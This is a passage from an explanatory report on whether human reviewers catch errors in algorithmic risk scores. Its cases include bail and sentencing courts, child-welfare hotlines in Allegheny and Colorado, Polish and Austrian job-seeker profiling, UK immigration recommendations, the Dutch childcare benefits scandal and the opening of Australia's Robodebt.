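The judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the software did not have. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four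 shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

These explanations are more tentative than the main result because they depend on sorting the judges into two groups with noisy estimates. The differences in performance do seem to reflect skill, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half. Letting only the better judges override the software would therefore make sense, but the court would struggle to identify them. The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise, and neither years of experience nor a law degree helped to predict performance. The only characteristic that helped was a past career in law enforcement, and judges with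 that background were less likely to be in the better group.

The study supports Green's claim that people usually override software in the wrong cases. But all 62 judges saw the software's recommendations, so the study does not show whether they would have decided better without them.

### Virginia's young defendants

The bail judges in that city could legally consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges may have other aims, such as punishing offenders in proportion to their blame, so when they depart from a risk score, they have not necessarily predicted badly.

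In the early 2000s Virginia began scoring people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences in order to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. The scores still affected sentences. Defendants who just qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

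Overall, sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, while the incarceration rate stayed the same. If judges were locking up riskier people, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. The judges' discretion spared many young people from incarceration. Many of these overrides would look like mistakes to someone who counts only reoffending, but not to a judge who thinks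 a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail the young, whatever the law tells them to consider, and that researchers have mistaken this reluctance for bad prediction. This is a serious challenge to the findings about the 62 judges, but Angelova and colleagues partly answer it by comparing judges with the software separately for younger and older defendants. If leniency towards the young explained the results, judges should have done about as well as the software within each age group. Angelova and colleagues found instead that at least 74% of judges did worse than the software in every subgroup examined, including those based on age, race, education and the seriousness of the charge.

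Judges' discretion did less to protect black defendants in Virginia. The 2019 version found no evidence that the tool had widened racial disparities across the state, although a moderate increase was possible. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac also cite Albright's 2019 paper on bail decisions in Kentucky as part of the work that had raised concerns about risk scores and racial disparities.

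The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), puts more weight on judges' other aims. It describes their departures from the recommendations as systematic and "suggestive of alternative objectives", and concludes that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. If judges had followed the recommendations strictly, incarceration would have fallen, but young people would have received longer sentences. The abstract no longer mentions race. But in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that race still predicted departures from the recommendations, along with age, marital status and employment, and that black defendants received longer sentences. Judges' "alternative objectives" may therefore include racial bias as well as mercy towards the young, which many people would defend.

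### A trial in Wisconsin

The Dane County data come from a randomised trial of a risk score in a real criminal court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first such trial. The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the defendant's scores and a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets defendants go if they sign a promise to return. The judge received no printout for odd-numbered cases.

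In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's criminal history, job or family. Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial and found that seeing the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate. They counted it as an error to set cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or to give a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was rearrested. Researchers can't observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but randomisation still lets them compare decisions made with and without the score. Both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would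 behave well if released. If the judge releases 20 more of these people per 1,000 cases after seeing the score, the judge must also be setting unnecessary bail for 20 fewer, even if researchers can't identify them.

Comparing the judge with the software alone is harder, because the software never decided a case by itself. When the judge set cash bail and the software recommended a signature bond, nobody could observe how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range, from all of these defendants behaving well to none of them doing so. Even with this uncertainty, the software alone would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher when the researchers counted only new violent crime.

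They also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide the cases using the same information as the PSA. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors. Llama 3 is now an old model and had only a dozen facts about each defendant, so this result is weak evidence of what current models could do with a full file.

Whether the data favoured the judge over the software depended on how bad each kind of error is considered. When the outcome was missing court, the data favoured the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. Below these thresholds, the data did not clearly favour either. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as interim, and the full data could change them.

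### Why the results differ

The judge in Wisconsin did better than the software, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse. Much of this difference may come from how the researchers compared them. Angelova and colleagues set the software's release rate equal to each judge's, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the software's actual recommendations, including their severity. In cases where the Wisconsin judge did not see the software's advice, the software recommended cash bail about 36% of the time and the judge set it about 25% of the time.

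A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend bail for too many of them if someone chooses the wrong cutoff, the score at which the recommendation changes. Such a tool would look better under the method used for the mid-Atlantic city, which credits its ranking, than under the method used in Wisconsin, which penalises its cutoff. The two results are therefore compatible. If the cutoff is the main problem, an agency can move it, which would be simpler than relying on judges to override the tool case by case.

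The tools and the judges also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own tool and tested it on local defendants, whereas the PSA calculates its scores the same way everywhere. Judges in that city generally decided from the report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The Wisconsin judge sometimes heard from lawyers on both sides, and may have learned more that the software did not account for.

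In a similar trial in Utah, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, studied 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files without a hearing. This time the judges were harsher than the PSA's recommendations. In 52.7% of the cases where judges did not see the recommendation, they set cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. This happened in 46.1% of the cases where they did see it. The local court matters a great deal, so an agency cannot assume that human review will make decisions more lenient or harsher than a tool recommends.

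Results can also change when researchers make different assumptions about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or incarceration by up to 41.9%. Rambachan later used the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' aims, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Letting an algorithm decide only the kinds of case where judges made those mistakes was an improvement, but whether it was better to let the algorithm decide every case depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

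Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons between people and algorithms give mixed results, and that risk scores have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing. They also see no evidence that judges rely on the scores too much. But judges have more independence than most officials who review software's output, and may be more willing to disagree with it. Evidence about judges therefore does not show that a benefits clerk with 400 files would avoid relying on software too much.

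### Is rearrest a good measure?

All of these studies treat a later event, usually a missed court date or a new arrest, as evidence that releasing someone was a mistake. Rearrest is a poor measure of crime because many crimes go unreported and police make more arrests where they have more resources. Two people who behave identically can have different records if one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the tool was trained on similar arrest records, it may appear accurate partly because it predicts where the police will be.

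Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in missed court dates as a measure, since they depend less on policing. But a defendant can miss a date because they fled or because the bus was late. Angelova and colleagues found broadly similar results whether they counted missed dates, all new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. None of these measures includes crimes that the police never learned about.

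Even a perfect record of crime would not show whether a particular decision was sensible. When Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better tool than Virginia's, theirs explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. With so much unpredictable, some well-judged releases will end badly. Researchers can learn something from averages over thousands of cases, but voters and the press tend to assess a judge by a single case that went wrong.

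Asking only what defendants would do if released also overlooks whether bail would change the outcome. Suppose two people would both commit a crime if the judge released them without bail, but cash bail would stop only one of them. A risk score doesn't distinguish between the two, and neither does a study that counts bail as the correct decision for both. Bail burdens the person it wouldn't stop, and in some cases it might make a new crime more likely, for instance if that person loses a job while in jail. Imai and colleagues propose evaluating decisions by what would happen both with and without bail, and by how bad each result would be.

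Someone has to choose how much weight to give each harm. In Utah, judges who saw the PSA's recommendations set cash bail less often, so their decisions looked better the more weight Imai and colleagues gave to the harm of cash bail. Angelova and colleagues estimate that using the software at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, a benefit they value at $2.8 million, or roughly $9,000 per offence. They estimate that releasing every defendant would free about 1,950 more people a year and recover $58 million in earnings and government benefits, or roughly $30,000 per person. They deliberately used low estimates for the cost of each crime, and a victim might well put it higher. But on these numbers, jailing someone unnecessarily does about three times as much damage as a typical offence, and a count of rearrests doesn't include that damage.

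## Where has human review caught errors?

In bail cases, researchers often cannot tell which risk scores were wrong. After a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, other researchers could work out what the scores should have been, which gave them an unusual chance to study overrides.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at Allegheny County's hotline take calls about possible child abuse and neglect and decide which families an investigator should visit. Since August 2016 they have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The original version used county records on child welfare, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health. One model predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care, and another whether someone would report the child again. The tool converted each prediction into a number from 1 to 20 and displayed the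 highest number for any child named in the call. If a child scored 18 or more for foster placement, the tool flagged the call for "mandatory" investigation, but staff could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have little or none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares the scores shown to workers with the scores the models produce from the correct records.

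The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers 10,946 calls in which staff had a choice about investigating. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and correct in the rest. Most errors were small, and some arose only because information about a family changed after the call. But 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had a mandatory flag did not get one.

Among calls that displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others, which suggests that they were not simply following the screen. Investigators then found that more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low needed services, compared with 15% of the others.

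The 2020 paper also reports that staff resisted wrong flags. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, even though closing a flagged call required a supervisor's approval. This is weak evidence, because the 2022 version counts only 41 wrongly flagged calls, which makes the margin of error around 57% about 15 points either way. The 2022 version also finds hints of automation bias in these calls. Staff seemed to investigate them more often than similar calls without a flag, and the families seemed less likely to need services.

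The evidence on scores that were too low is much stronger. The fault did not occur at random, so families whose scores were too low might have differed from the rest in ways that staff could see. The 2022 version therefore compares calls with the same corrected score, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the worker. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Among families that staff investigated, the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high. It seems that these families were in more danger than even the corrected score suggested and that staff recognized this.

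After the tool was introduced, staff investigated 77% of the calls that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the other calls, down from 61%. These changes suggest that staff were not simply ignoring the tool.

### Did the same staff make decisions fairer?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the staff's decisions with a hypothetical rule under which the county would investigate every child who scored 15 or more and no others. The rule would have led to investigations of 71% of black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of nine points.

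The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in their *Extended Analysis* of the paper. The gap was now 17.9 points for the rule and 7.1 for staff. But in the new data the rule would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%, so the two no longer selected similar numbers of families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* avoids this problem by holding the number of investigations constant. Investigating the highest-scoring calls would have produced a gap of 15 points between calls involving black children and other calls, compared with nine points for staff.

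In the corrected data, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so staff may have kept deciding much as they had before rather than doing anything new to narrow it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, give the tool more credit, estimating from a longer run of data that its introduction narrowed the gap by 3.3 points. Two of them helped build the tool, and they call the comparison with a tool-only rule "purely theoretical" because the county never meant to use the tool without people. That description of the rule is fair, but measuring what staff contribute requires comparing their decisions with what the tool would have done alone.

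A smaller gap does not necessarily mean fewer errors, because children in one group may be in more danger on average. In 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors at the hotline, which gives a better idea of what staff were correcting. In one case, the tool gave a family the maximum score of 20, largely because of the family's long history with public services, as the caseworker had expected. The caseworker wanted to close the call because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. In another case, the tool gave a low score to a call alleging that a mother had withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The caseworker wanted an investigation because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

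### When people and AI beat either alone

Allegheny is one county, and most experiments have been less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare different kinds of test. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites an earlier review in which people with algorithmic help did best in only 16 of 53 studies.

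The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

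An agency that has already decided to use software needs to know whether adding a human reviewer would improve on the software alone. A reviewer would have raised the software's accuracy by 17 points in the bird experiment and lowered it by four points in the hotel review experiment. The overall figure of −0.23 does not measure this difference, because in some experiments it compares the combination of reviewer and software with people working alone.

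Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who were worse at their task than the AI, fit this pattern. Vaccaro's results varied greatly, however, and much of the variation is unexplained. Most came from researchers' own test platforms rather than working agencies. But in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many mandates require.

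Even if review works best when people make better decisions than the software, an agency may still have reason to buy the software, because it can help with part of the decision. Allegheny's records, for example, contain hundreds of pieces of information about a family, and a worker with a caller on the line will struggle to use them all. The tool summarises the records but doesn't use information from the call.

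### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting whether the county would remove the child from home within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child welfare and did not take the new allegation into account.

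Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries afterwards. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, but that result was only narrowly statistically significant. Teams shifted investigations towards children who were coming to harm and away from children in better health, without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring children more often.

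Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes to find out how a score could help people who did not follow it. Teams with the score seem to have paid more attention to things it did not cover, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report. The score may have let them spend less time piecing together the family's history and more time on the allegation.

The trial compared teams with and without the score. It could not include a group in which the tool decided alone, partly because the law would not allow it. For example, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, yet the county must investigate. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated how the tool would have done alone, and concluded that the teams with the tool probably did better. This estimate is less certain than the randomised result. The trial is part of a research programme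 led by the tool's developers, but when they built the tool they did not have access to the hospital records that Grimon and Mills used to judge it.

### What these reviewers had

The best-supported explanation for these successes is that the reviewers had information that did not come from the software. Hotline staff in Allegheny heard the allegation and could open the correct records while the tool was misreading them. The Colorado teams also knew about an allegation that the software did not use. Such information is not enough on its own, because the 62 bail judges also had some and only about a tenth of them outperformed the software.

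The effect of expertise is harder to assess. Allegheny's staff had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors wonder whether people hired later would do as well, but they could not test this with their data. Vaccaro and colleagues found that results did not differ significantly between types of participant, such as experts and members of the public, but differed greatly depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. A reviewer's qualifications therefore matter less than how well they make the decision compared with the software.

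The reviewers also had some time, but none of these studies varied how much. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each family, so review does not always need hours. Team members worked together, one looking up records while another took notes. Allegheny's caseworkers also passed each call to a supervisor and often asked one another for advice. In Skitka's flight simulator, a second crew member made no significant difference, perhaps because both people were watching the same instruments. Colleagues are more likely to help if one of them remembers the family from an earlier call, as one did while Cheng and colleagues were observing.

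Feedback on outcomes seems less important than one might expect. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that, before the tool was introduced, Allegheny's call screeners did not learn what happened to families after they made a recommendation. If that remained true afterwards, the screeners caught erroneously low scores without such feedback. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study practised with feedback but still rejected many correct recommendations. Feedback might help reviewers improve over the years, but it cannot give them missing facts about the current case.

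Reviewers also need some sign that a score is wrong. A score of 4 looks odd beside a thick file and an alarming call, but OxRec's swapped formulas gave probation officers no such clue. Even in Allegheny, staff could correct individual decisions without realising that the software was broken. De-Arteaga and her co-authors think staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind its scores, but they worry that staff might then have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

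### What Allegheny leaves open

The Allegheny studies show that staff did not blindly follow wrong scores, but they cannot show how often the final decisions were right. The corrected score is only what the tool should have displayed, and it can still be wrong about a child. When staff closed a call, no investigator visited, so nobody learned what a visit would have found.

Later events only partly show whether hotline staff were right to investigate. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that a child can be at risk without needing foster care, because the county can help the family in other ways. They found cases that staff treated as high risk but that models trained to predict foster placement did not. The visit may also reduce the danger, so a good decision to investigate would look like a false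 alarm if researchers counted only later placements.

Stapleton and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to measure accuracy. They counted an investigation as correct if the county later removed the child or someone soon reported the child again, and a closed call as correct if neither happened. With the original data, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time and staff 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. The researchers no longer think these figures show which was more accurate. Hotline staff also told them that they were trying to determine whether the child was safe now, not to predict either event.

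Allegheny's results also probably would not transfer to fast, high-volume work. The 10,946 calls came in over 17 months, or about 21 a day for the whole office. Staff had other calls to handle too, but this is still very different from one official clearing 400 benefit files in a day. The hotline worker can ask the caller another question, while the official may have only the form the software used.

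Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on the kind of error. Allegheny's staff were good at noticing danger that the score had missed, which a frightening phone call can reveal. An official reviewing fraud accusations has to notice when the software has flagged an innocent person, whose file may contain nothing that proves their innocence. Allegheny had only 41 cases of the closest equivalent, a mandatory flag on a family that should not have had one.

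## What did human review do in controversial public programmes?

Allegheny's hotline workers could compare a score with what a caller was telling them. Clerks in Polish job centres could make a similar check because they interviewed each unemployed person. They also had formal authority to depart from the computer's result, but almost never used it.

### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas, explains the method. The software used 24 pieces of information. Some, such as age, gender, disability and time out of work, came from registration, and most of the rest came from an interview the clerk conducted at the computer. Each answer earned up to eight points, and the total determined the profile. Profile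 II, which covered 65% of the unemployed, gave access to the widest range of services, including training and subsidised work. Only 2% were in Profile I. The remaining 33% were in Profile III. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, they lost access to most programmes and had no right of appeal.

The interview questions sounded open, but the clerk had to choose each answer from a fixed list. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. If someone had lost their driving licence and was also caring for a sick parent, the clerk could record only one answer. The clerk could in principle change the resulting profile, but the rules made this difficult, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. Niklas also found that the software's procedure for changing a profile did not match the law.

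Clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. There is little reason to think the other profiles were nearly all right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied their psychometric model. They had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis. If the software put even 5% of people in the wrong profile, the clerks could have corrected at most a fifth of the mistakes, and only if every change was right.

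The override rate leaves out some of what the clerks did. Niklas reports that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk who has learned which answers lead to Profile II can enter them, and the record will then show that the clerk agreed with the software.

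This hidden discretion probably helped some people, but only those with a sympathetic clerk. It also concealed the software's mistakes from the ministry. When a clerk openly rejects a bad profile, the ministry has evidence that the formula may be wrong. But if the clerk enters a more convenient answer instead, the formula appears to have worked, and anyone who later tries to improve it will be using false data.

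*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on software. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also affected how well front-line staff could oversee the profiling. This seems right, because training on automation bias would have done little to help a clerk whose manager had forbidden changes.

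The designers had meant the tool to be advisory, with the clerk making the final decision. But its supporters promoted profiling as technical and scientific, which *Changing social citizenship through information technology* calls a "smokescreen" for changes to unemployed people's social rights. The same language helped to justify keeping the scoring rules secret, and gave clerks a reason to think the computer's results were more reliable than their own judgement.

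No court decided whether the clerks' review was real before the system ended. Poland's Ombudsman took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018, on procedural grounds, that the rules on profiling violated data protection standards. A later government abandoned the system. The earlier government could have met the Tribunal's objection by following the right procedure, without making the profiles easier to change.

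### Austria's second opinion

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, also wanted to sort job seekers into three groups. It began developing its Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) in 2016 and planned to make advisers use it from January 2021. According to a judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, the tool used facts such as age group, gender, health, care duties, occupation and work history to estimate a person's chance of working for a certain number of days within a set period. People with medium prospects were to receive the most support, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* explains. Those with low prospects would have kept access to 90% to 95% of support measures but lost access to the expensive specialist training.

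Advisers would have had much more information and support than the Polish clerks. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, they saw an explanation of each classification and could ask a colleague in their regional office to check whether it was plausible. They could correct the result, and the software could not later overwrite the correction. They also had to interview job seekers before assessing them, and record any disagreement with them about their prospects.

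Advisers could learn things in the interview that AMAS left out, including motivation, debt, addiction and housing problems. The tool's measure of education stopped at a high school diploma, so an adviser would have had to account for a university degree separately. These were good conditions for review by the standards of the earlier experiments, because advisers had relevant information that was missing from the software.

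Nobody knows how often advisers would have used these powers in normal work. The AMS ran a pilot from the end of 2018 but never required every adviser to use the tool. Advisers may also be more attentive and careful in a pilot than in a routine they repeat several times a day.

Doris Allhutter and colleagues, who examined the project in 2020, noticed that the AMS praised the tool's precision but also described it as a "second opinion" that advisers were free to reject. The two descriptions are compatible, but an adviser who hears how precise the tool is may reasonably decide not to override it.

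The AMS wanted AMAS to make its allocation of support more efficient. But advisers save no time on the assessment if they assess each person as thoroughly as before and then consider the score as well. If they save time by accepting the score, they are no longer treating it as a second opinion. The Austrian data protection authority argued that shorter consultations could lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The AMS might still have gained from better targeting, even without shorter interviews.

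The authority banned AMAS in August 2020, effective January 2021, unless the AMS obtained a suitable legal basis for it. The authority accepted that the AMS's guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but said that these internal instructions did not bind the AMS and that some decisions might still be based entirely on the score.

In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court, a lower court, overturned the ban. It held that the decision was not automated because the guidelines clearly left it with the adviser. The court treated whether advisers would copy the score as a separate question from whether the data processing was lawful. On that reasoning, an agency could satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR by instructing staff to make the decision themselves, even if they then copied the score.

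The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected this in December 2023, two weeks after the EU Court's judgment on SCHUFA's credit scores. It held that AMAS itself could be an automated decision even though advisers had the final say, if the score played a decisive part in assigning people to groups. The advisers' training might show that the score was not the only basis for the decision, but the score could still have been decisive. The lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back.

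SCHUFA had left uncertain whether its test applies when the same body calculates the score and makes the decision. The AMS did both, and the Austrian court applied the test.

On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS, after examining how advisers were supposed to use the tool. It called their involvement "not merely formal, but rather substantive", according to PPC Land. The court relied on the training, the explanations, the power to correct a score and the service's plan to monitor corrections and intervene if advisers routinely accepted the results. It rejected the authority's expert reports on people's tendency to follow algorithms and found no indication that these advisers would treat AMAS as decisive.

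That finding is a prediction based on the design of the process, and it might have been correct. The monitoring was an improvement on the Polish system, because an override rate below 1%, like Poland's, would have been a reason to investigate. But Polish clerks were also formally allowed to change profiles, and their low override rate became visible only after the system was in general use. A court that assesses review before that point can examine instructions and training materials, but it has little evidence of how reviewers behave.

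The AMS won its case too late to benefit from the ruling. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says the decision supports continued use of AMAS, but the AMS had deleted the tool's data in autumn 2020 and put the loss at about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said the AMS would not revive AMAS and that one would probably use AI today instead of the old regression calculations. The ruling may therefore matter most to whoever designs the successor, since it suggests which features of a review process an Austrian court will accept.

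### The Home Office's immigration recommendations

Britain's IPIC acts a step earlier than the two employment tools, by helping to choose which cases officials consider. The Home Office told the ICO that "business rules" search immigration records for people who meet certain conditions and suggest what action to consider next. Managers can filter the results to suit operational priorities, and the software ranks them by priority. A member of staff then accepts a recommendation if the action seems appropriate and rejects it if not. Privacy International found in the training materials that the recommendations cover EU Settlement Scheme cases, conditions of immigration bail, and deportations.

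As with Homeland Security's towers, officials cannot review cases the software misses, such as that of a person who should have had their bail conditions relaxed but who was never selected by the rules.

Having to explain each rejection gives officials a reason to accept a recommendation when they are unsure or behind with their work. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and each explanation takes three minutes. Rejecting one in five would add 36 minutes to the day compared with accepting them all.

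The Home Office says it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject. This removes one possible source of pressure, but the extra work of explaining a rejection still discourages staff from rejecting recommendations. The explanations could help the ministry find faulty rules, and requiring them need not overwhelm an official's judgement. Kentucky's bail judges still rejected about half of the recommendations they received, though they only had to give a two-word reason. The Home Office could keep the useful information and remove the imbalance by asking for a short reason whether officials accept or reject a recommendation.

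The ministry could also use the explanations to count rejections by type of case and office, but it does not appear to have published any such figures. The rules are partly secret. The ICO's *Home Office* (2024), a decision on a freedom of information request, allowed the ministry to withhold information about them under an exemption that protects immigration controls. This secrecy has some justification, because people who knew the rules might be able to avoid them, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether a recommendation rested on a good reason or whether the official could have recognised a bad one.

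Privacy International took the matter back to the same regulator on 18 August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* covers both IPIC and a second tool that helps to review electronic monitoring. The group's summary, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK*, alleges that migrants seem to face automated decisions without adequate human review and know too little about the tools to challenge them. The group relied on documents that other organisations had obtained and on evidence from migrants' lawyers. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the algorithms.

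The ICO does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. The evidence so far shows that the interface makes agreement easier, but not how often officials agreed when they should not have. Measuring that would require rejection rates and a fresh review of a sample of accepted cases.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax administration used a model to help decide which claims to check for errors and fraud. The model learned from earlier claims that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It gave each new claim a risk score, and the claims with the highest scores went to officials for review. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

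Amnesty International, which investigated the system in 2021, found that the officials who reviewed these claims received no information about what had produced the high scores. A high score gave them grounds for suspicion but no indication of what to look for. An official who knew that foreign nationality had raised a score could have discounted the score or complained about the model.

Officials' own checks could easily have made the model seem better than it was. Suppose 30% of all claims contain some small mistake, such as a wrong number of hours or a missing document. An official who checks 1,000 flagged claims will find about 300 with mistakes even if the model picked them at random. The official would need to check some unflagged claims as well to discover this. Because the model was trained on claims that officials had classed as incorrect, mistakes found this way could also have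 led it to select more people like those it had already selected.

For years the tax administration interpreted the law to mean that a parent who had failed to pay or document a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the entire allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until October 2019. An official could therefore read a file carefully, find a real mistake, apply the rule as the courts then interpreted it and still do a family a grave injustice.

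Although the model was formally only decision support, Amnesty reported that parents it selected had their payments suspended while the tax administration investigated them. A later decision in a parent's favour came too late for nursery bills due during the suspension.

The tax administration does not seem to have published how often officials cleared a flagged claim. The model was also only one part of the scandal. Teams of officials needed no algorithm to cut off whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency the parents used. More human involvement would not obviously have helped, since people in the organisation were already treating parents as fraudsters.

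A Dutch parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. Tens of thousands of parents became eligible for compensation. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using nationality in the risk model.

### What Australia lost by removing the checks

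Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips showing when the person had earned the money. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the government moved most of that work to software and to the recipients. People received a letter telling them to confirm or correct their income. If they did not supply enough evidence, the software divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

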